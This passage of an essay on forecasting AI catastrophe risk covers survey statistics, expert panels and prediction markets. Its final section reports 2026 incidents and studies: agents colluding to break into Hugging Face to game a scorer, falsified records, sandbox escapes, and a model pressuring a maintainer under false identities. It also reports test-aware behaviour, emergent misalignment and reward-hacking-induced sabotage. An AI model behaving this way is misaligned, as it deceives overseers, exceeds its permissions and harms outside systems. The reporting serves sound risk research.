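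Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, discussed another average, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* results, takes the *n*th root and converts that back into a probability. For risks of 50% and 1%, this gives about 9%. One commenter considered it a good default for combining the opinions of equally well-informed forecasters, though Ord had objected to it in an earlier discussion. Another asked whether any interpretation of probability would justify using it to average over possible worlds. The coin-toss example suggests that none would, because over many repetitions of that gamble, death would occur about 25% of the time, not 9%. Bates's 1.6% is therefore a poor replacement for the survey's 18.7% as a probability of catastrophe.

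Correlation between the steps also affects the estimate. If the probabilities in the six-step example are either all 90% or all 10%, the mean risk rises from 1.6% to 27%. Real beliefs probably fall between these two cases, since someone who learned that alignment was hard would also expect misaligned systems to do more damage and be harder to contain.

The structure of a model can matter as much as its inputs. In a follow-up essay, Bates changed the model so that researchers could solve alignment either before or after AI became capable of causing a catastrophe, which reduced the estimated risk by around a third. The original model excludes catastrophes that people cause on purpose with AI they control. On average, respondents gave a 37.5% chance that somebody would deliberately give human-level AI a catastrophic task, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying this by the probabilities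 of those steps gives about 27%, compared with 18.7% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Not every deliberate attempt would succeed, but the model counts even successful ones as "no AI catastrophe".

The mean is what matters for a bet, but the spread shows which facts are worth finding out. Bates recommended spending more on learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, beginning with how hard alignment is. If the six steps are either all 90% likely or all 10% likely, learning which would move a forecaster's estimate from 27% to either 53% or almost zero. A more precise estimate of any single step would change it much less.

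## Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets

Carlsmith, Christiano and Soares spent far longer on their estimates than survey respondents do, but they belong to a small community whose members influence one another. Surveys and forecasting panels collect briefer judgements from many more people. Most cover only the worst outcomes, and the few that cover the whole range use categories that don't correspond to shares of attainable value.

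### Five long-run outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

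AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 responses from researchers who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences, a response rate of 17%. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The journal article *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) analyses both surveys and reports results from a 2019 survey in which another team asked machine learning researchers a similar question.

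| Outcome | 2019, median | 2022, median | 2022, mean | 2023, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| On balance good | 27% | 20% | 26% | 25–30% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 17% | 10–17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% | 14% | 5% |

The 2023 ranges run from the lowest to the highest median among groups such as academics, people in industry and people who studied in Asia. In 2016, the median was 20% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. The median for extremely good outcomes has since fallen, while the median for extremely bad ones has stayed the same.

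The 2022 medians add up to only 60% because they were calculated separately for each outcome. The means add up to 99% after rounding, so they can serve as a probability distribution. On average, researchers in 2022 gave 61% to the three middle outcomes.

How strongly these answers count against two clusters depends on what respondents meant by the labels. "On balance good" presumably means better than a future without such machines, not better than extinction. A "more or less neutral" effect leaves humanity's prospects unchanged, and those could be almost anywhere on the value scale. Common-sense utopia would surely count as extremely good, yet on a linear view it is worth about 10⁻²². A respondent who puts 90% on the top two outcomes may therefore still expect almost all attainable value to be lost. "Extremely bad" covers both extinction and futures that are much worse.

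In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these net optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Net optimists therefore made up more than half of the respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

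The surveys also ask how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, including several bad outcomes that humanity would survive. In 2023, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals caused less concern. In the December 2024 survey, 46% and 43% of respondents rated two such scenarios that highly, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. These answers don't translate into probabilities, because a scenario can cause concern either because it is likely or because it would be disastrous.

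Other polls ask each person to choose one answer. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors that Grace and colleagues cite, 20% were extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, 52% somewhat optimistic, 15% somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a fairly or very good long-run effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of the outcomes. For example, someone who sees a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of a wonderful future could choose "very good".

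### What a change of wording does

Besides the question with five outcomes, AI Impacts asked each respondent to the 2023 survey one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Differences between the answers to these three questions should therefore come from the wording and from chance.

| What the question asked about | Median | Gave at least 10% |
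|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, as one of five | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 10% | 51% |

The last event is a special case of the one above it, so it can't be more likely, yet respondents gave it a higher probability. The same thing happened in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested that the result might be noise, or that people find an outcome more believable when the question supplies a cause. Noise is a weaker explanation now, because 1,982 people answered these two questions in 2023, up from 311 in 2022.

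The means differ more than the medians. In 2023, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome 9% on average when it was one of five outcomes, but gave extinction or disempowerment 16.2% when the question had no deadline and listed no other outcomes. Perhaps some respondents considered disempowerment bad on balance but not extremely bad. The format may also matter, because someone with no idea might answer 20% when there are five outcomes and 50% when there are two, just as the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided. If the format explains the difference, surveys that leave out the middle outcomes exaggerate how likely people think catastrophe is.

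Answers about timing are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Some respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing, which implied 17 years, and others gave its probability at fixed dates, which implied 34. The 2023 respondents also put a 50% chance on machines doing every task by 2047 but on machines being able to do every job only by 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

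The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, found a much larger effect when it asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other graduates'.

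Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that researchers who write 5% mean something tiny. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that someone who believed in a 0.0001% chance but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also give 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant minuscule numbers too. This is a good reason to think respondents mean the numbers they enter. But people can sincerely report 5% without having a stable belief, and the same people could have sincerely answered 0.1% to a different question.

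The median can mislead when people answer in round numbers. On the version with no deadline, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. Many people choose exactly 5% or exactly 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share giving at least 10% passes half.

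### Who answers

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find from the chosen conferences and journals, describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, and pays respondents $50 or the equivalent. In 2023, 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so at most 5% could have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. The December 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and had a response rate of 10%. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in those conferences and journals.

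Low response rates could bias the survey results. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If every non-respondent would have given it less, which is very unlikely, the true share would be about 9%. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. These gaps probably had little effect on the results, because opinions differed little between industry and academia, and women, who expected somewhat less extreme outcomes, were only about a tenth of the people contacted.

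The survey's 5% median for extinction or disempowerment doesn't come from people who fear AI being keener to take part. Grace checked the respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%.

It is less clear how much more worried people are if they have thought about the subject. One table by Grace and colleagues shows that 71% of those who had thought about it a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. Another table gives both groups a median of 5%. If the tables divide people in the same way, they can't both be right, since a group in which 71% gave more than 10% must have a median above 10%. On the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 9% for those who had thought about the subject a lot and 5% for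 those who had thought about it little. That difference might arise because worry leads people to think about AI more, rather than the reverse.

Self-selected audiences give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University event answered nearly the same question before the discussion began. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. The audience's interest in the topic probably explains much of the gap, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and it was asked after more than two years of further AI progress.

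Collections of interviews are even less representative. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that safety team members are over-represented, as Palisade acknowledges.

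### Extinction and disempowerment in one number

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers that attendees agreed to share had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which pulled the mean above the median.

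The question combines two very different outcomes. One attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and said disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were alive. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives now.

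Suppose two attendees both answer 25%. The first means a 20% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a prosperous but powerless humanity, and the second means 5% and 20%. On an easygoing view, a prosperous, powerless humanity might still have a mostly-great future. If so, and if the attendees agree about everything else, the second gives mostly-great futures 15 percentage points more than the first. The survey records the same answer for both, even though they disagree about the probability of outcomes between extinction and the best future.

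Of the 59 attendees, 43 also favoured more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected human-level AI after 2032. These answers don't show that attendees consider human takeover more likely, because the question was about extra resources and someone could favour more work on human takeover because fewer people work on it.

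The summit's organisers invited people who already work on existential risk, most of whom had presumably concluded that the risk is high. One critic complained that the organisers also selected partly for agreement with a particular group's ideas, then circulated essays advocating some of them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the essays, and that their views varied widely. The answers still come from one professional network, and 59 similar answers from people who read the same essays are much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones.

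### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, FRI held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the median for each group. The intervals show the statistical uncertainty of each median, not the spread of opinion.

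| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', though their intervals overlap slightly because the expert groups were small. Individual estimates differed far more than these medians do. They ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero and the highest and lowest 5% of answers.

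The gap between superforecasters and AI experts remained after they debated the question. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but on questions that usually resolve within months or a few years. AI experts know the technology better, but people who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to specialise in its risks.

Surviving until 2100 wouldn't settle the disagreement either. Humanity's chance of surviving AI until then is 99.62% if the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is right, and 97% if the risk is 3%. Survival would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.03, and someone who began with equal confidence in both figures would end the century 50.7% confident in the lower one. Evidence from the intervening years, such as how AI systems behave as they gain power, could distinguish between the two figures much better.

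The tournament's extinction question does not distinguish between outcomes in which people survive. A takeover that left people alive would count as no extinction, as would a permanent dictatorship. A forecaster could therefore accept the 0.38% figure and still be very pessimistic about the value of the future. The figure is also not directly comparable with the 5% or 10% from AI Impacts, because they are probabilities of different events.

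| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same as for AI researchers | 40–60% | 50.5% |

### Harms short of extinction

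The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Many of its questions are about events that would leave most people alive. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

One question was whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035.

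An event that kills 50 people would be a tragedy but would hardly change the long-run value of the future, so we can learn very little from the 62% about how likely the outcomes between extinction and the best future are. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts on this question, though they were less pessimistic than experts about extinction in the tournament, so they evidently don't just give low probabilities to everything bad that AI might do.

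The panel also considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The next table gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
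|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An overall forecast requires a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel, said that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for an intermediate scenario. If the intermediate scenario is no safer than the slow one and no more dangerous than the rapid one, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This calculation is rough because it combines medians and averages. A commenter argued that the post misreported the answers about the scenarios by presenting them as probabilities.

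The panel's figure includes extinction that happens over a few years, but also disasters from which civilisation fully recovers. It excludes a takeover or dictatorship that kills few people. The forecasts about democracy give limited information about such outcomes. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the index the panel uses. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that the number will reach four or more by 2040, and a 5% chance that it will reach five or more. These figures suggest that experts take one route to a lock-in seriously, but they aren't probabilities of a lock-in, because authoritarian governments can fall.

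*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports far higher probabilities for outcomes it also calls catastrophic, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses between 2025 and 2030. The figures come from a Delphi study, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of reaching that level if people carried on as usual. With pragmatic safeguards, five still did, including inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

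If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 89%. If they all depended on the same cause, it might be little more than 10%. Forecasts by LEAP's experts imply a chance of only about 16% (25% of 62%) by 2031 for an event that could be much smaller. The two groups may be counting different things, since unemployment could cost $100 billion without any single event. People who assess a long list of dangers one at a time may also overestimate the probability of each.

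### Benefits and satisfaction

LEAP's tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered AI's potential benefits. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. The median forecast was for life expectancy in the United States to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Advanced economies have recently grown by about 2% a year. The median expert expected them to grow by 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, and gave a one in ten chance of at least 10% growth.

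The same forecasts showed little change in life satisfaction. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the global average was 5.44 in 2025. In most groups and scenarios, the median forecast for 2040 was 5.5 to 5.6, and no median exceeded 6.1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* quotes forecasters who pointed out that the average had barely changed through a financial crisis and a pandemic, as well as some who expected the new wealth to be unevenly shared or feared a crisis of purpose.

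A world with much better health and slightly more satisfaction is a plausible outcome between catastrophe and the best future, but its place on the value scale is uncertain. People may rate their lives against what they have come to expect, so average satisfaction could stay flat even if lives improved greatly. The forecasts also stop in 2040, while on a linear view of value, nearly all the value at stake depends on what happens much later, among people or digital minds who can't be polled today.

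The panel has also forecast the overall size of AI's impact. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". A technology can be that important and still do more harm than good, so this forecast doesn't show whether AI's impact will be beneficial.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Yet public participants in LEAP considered a major harm event much less likely than experts did. Many people seem to expect AI to be bad for their country without expecting it to cause a dramatic disaster, which would put much of their probability on outcomes between the extremes.

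### The record so far

Forecasts about AI progress can eventually be checked, unlike forecasts about the value of the long-run future. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 when asked in 2016, by about 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023, and by 2042 in December 2024. After the 2022 survey, the estimate moved about 18 years earlier in less than three years.

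Respondents had good reason to update after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so the change isn't proof of error. But between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the expected date for AI to do every task moved thirteen years earlier. Of 18 tasks that the 2016 survey had also covered, 15 had later dates in the more recent surveys. These answers are hard to reconcile with a single consistent view of AI progress.

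Disagreement also limits how accurate most forecasters can be. In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, but that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own subjects.

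Short-term questions are the best way to find out whose forecasts deserve weight. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year. A good record on such questions would be some reason to trust a person's views on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust their views on whether a future run by AI would keep most of its value, which depends on politics, ethics and the goals of systems that don't exist yet.

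### A market on good outcomes

Prediction markets are supposed to reward people for being right. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share implies a probability. On Manifold, a website where people trade mainly with play money, Yudkowsky opened a market on what the reason will be if artificial general intelligence has an "okay" outcome. An outcome counts as okay if the future achieves at least 20% of attainable value. Traders choose from a list of possible reasons, including one for good outcomes that no other option describes.

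This market's prices are conditional on an okay outcome, so they don't give the probability of one. A trader who thinks that probability is 1% and another who thinks it is 90% could agree on every price. The market's threshold for an okay outcome is still unusually useful because it falls inside the range that most surveys leave out.

A high price on the unlisted option would mean that traders expect any good outcome to surprise them. But the option covers less each time someone adds a reason to the list, so its price could fall even if no one has learned anything new about AI.

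Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price when a market takes decades to resolve. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 15. If the market resolves in thirty years, the expected profit is 50%, or about 1.4% a year, and an ordinary investment would probably earn more. Traders can't invest play money elsewhere, but they can bet it on questions that resolve next week instead.

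A market on extinction itself would be worse, because nobody could collect on shares in "yes". Shares in "no" would pay out in every future where money still mattered to the buyer, so even someone who put the risk at 50% might pay nearly the full payout for them. The market price would then imply a risk close to zero, whatever traders believed. Markets on takeovers or dictatorships that people survive would have less of this problem, but a trader might still doubt that anyone would honour the bet afterwards.

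Deciding whether a forecast event has happened is difficult even for ordinary questions. Forecasters in LEAP's ninth wave estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count, because the models had already been released.

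A close reading of the question was enough to resolve that dispute, but resolving Yudkowsky's market would require someone to estimate what fraction of attainable value a civilisation had achieved, perhaps long before it had used most of its resources. If people settled permanently and peacefully into common-sense utopia, a judge who valued that world at 0.8 would pay out, while one with a linear view of value would consider it a near-total loss.

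## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

Researchers can observe how present AI systems behave, though nobody can yet observe how much value a future run by superintelligence would keep. Present systems are partly aligned. They usually do what people ask, but during tests in 2026 some broke into outside companies' computer systems. The implications of this mixed behaviour for far more capable systems depend on why the failures happen and whether the same causes will persist as AI improves.

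### Ratings, tests and repairs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each major release, reporting its safety test results. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, repeated Anthropic's view that Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall, posed very low alignment risk, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the qualification that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, another Claude model. On 1 September, in the *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. It kept the rating at "low" in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

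These ratings apply to particular models with their present abilities and safeguards, so someone can accept all of them and still expect a later system to take over the world. The ratings are also reassuring partly because the models' abilities are limited. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* begins its argument with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. That part of the argument will weaken as models improve, even if their goals don't get any worse.

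Test results have improved quickly. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports that Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated situations.

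The trend is encouraging, since the newer models are more capable but leave the sandbox less often. But the trend starts from Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers an outlier for bad behaviour of this kind, so some of the decline may be a return to normal.

The newest models also express suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did that they are being tested. Suppose a model leaves the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. If it thinks 85% of scenarios are tests, researchers will measure a rate of about 3%. In principle, greater suspicion could therefore account for the whole improvement from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. Suspicion might also make test results look worse, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report,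 Anthropic expects the problem to grow as models become more capable.

There is also evidence that developers can repair failures they know about. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude work as an automated alignment researcher on ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. For all ten, Claude found changes to training that improved the model's score on a safety benchmark without making it less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't used, and on a model about 4.5 times as large.

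According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original score had been 60 out of 100, Claude would have raised it to 94 and the human researchers to 68.

This gives some support to Davidson's idea that each generation of AI could help align the next. But someone had already identified all ten failures and found a way to measure them before Claude began. Anthropic's tests had missed the failures that led it to change its rating.

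### Failures that spread

Training a model on one task can also damage its behaviour far beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The wider misbehaviour didn't appear when the training examples included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security.

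MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage research on AI safety. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the sabotage.

Both studies suggest that what a model learns from a bad example depends on what the example implies about the model's character. A small mistake in training could therefore have wide effects, but it might also be easy to fix if developers notice it.

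### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of cybersecurity problems. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the test. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

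Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept false solutions. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment but joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board while the attack was growing soon took part.

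Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that other agents could learn how to cheat. About 7% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined had falsified small parts of those records as an experiment. In the cases the investigators saw, the deception was aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but the same techniques could mislead people.

The investigation's terms excluded three questions that matter a lot for forecasting: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the evidence, even though about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

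Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

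AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, and it concludes that they acted as they did to complete the task. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a genie that grants a wish while ignoring anything its owner forgot to rule out.

Anthropic (2026) examined four more incidents, in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In the worst of these, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's first account largely accepted this explanation. Anthropic later edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and reran the model from that point. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour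 until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its behaviour therefore looks more like a failure to check for authorisation than a willingness to do harm regardless.

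The models the public can use may be a biased sample of what training produces. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and one of Anthropic's four incidents also involved an internal research model. A forecast of what training tends to produce should include research models like these.

The incidents are also a biased sample, because they became public when something went wrong. People rarely write reports about tests in which an agent did its work and stopped.

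### What a rate of 10 in 122 measures

Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. This rate applies to particular conditions and changes greatly with them. It is not the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. If each run had an 8% chance of causing one, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 30 runs would be 92%, and AISI completed 122 without any.

| Runs | Share with a serious unauthorised action |
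|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| The same reconstruction, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43, or 21% |
| AISI's challenge, all seven models | 10 of 122, or 8% |
| AISI's challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35, or 3% |
| Anthropic's past records with signs of internet access | 7 of 9.2 million |

Rates of 80% and about one in a million can both be accurate because the rows don't all count the same thing. AISI counted actions outside the scope of its test, while the last row includes only runs as serious as those in Anthropic's four known incidents. Many of the 9.2 million records also probably come from tasks that gave the model no reason to attack anything.

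AISI's overall rate depends partly on which models it included. Without Mythos 5, it would have been 1 in 79, or about 1%. AISI also gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs mistakenly made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and material that later ones used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

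To get from this rate to a probability of catastrophe, a forecaster would also need to estimate how often agents in ordinary use face similar incentives to take unsanctioned actions, how often those actions could do irreversible damage, and how often people and safeguards would fail to stop them. All three could change as AI becomes more capable.

### How far the record should move a forecaster

Even without those estimates, the behaviour of present systems can change a forecaster's beliefs about how hard alignment is. Alignment is easy if ordinary training and repairs will be enough even for superintelligence, and moderately hard if they will leave serious failures that take much more work to remove. Present systems behave well most of the time and developers have fixed known failures quickly, but there have also been several alarming incidents.

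Suppose this mixture is twice as likely if alignment is moderately hard as if it is easy. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Even odds that alignment is moderately hard become 2 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. For a forecaster who began at 20%, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2, which raises the probability to 33%.

The ratio of two is invented, but a much larger one would be hard to defend, because we should expect some good and some bad behaviour whether alignment is easy or moderately hard. Companies in a hurry will sometimes train models badly and test them in poorly secured environments, and models useful enough to sell will behave well most of the time.

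Applying the ratio again for every incident would also be a mistake, because the incidents of 2026 have causes in common. They all happened in cybersecurity tests, mostly with filters switched off, and several involved tasks that were impossible or seemed so. Each further incident of the same kind therefore adds less evidence than the first. Four pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of two, would turn even odds into 16 to 1, or 94%, only if they were independent.

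A third hypothesis is that alignment holds well enough until systems are much more capable than today's, then fails. If the forecaster starts with equal credence in all three hypotheses, the updated credences depend on how well the third predicts the way present systems have behaved.

| Hypothesis | Before | After, if late failure predicts the record as well as "moderately hard" does | After, if it predicts the record only as well as "easy" does |
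|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 20% | 25% |
| Moderately hard | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| Late failure | 33% | 40% | 25% |

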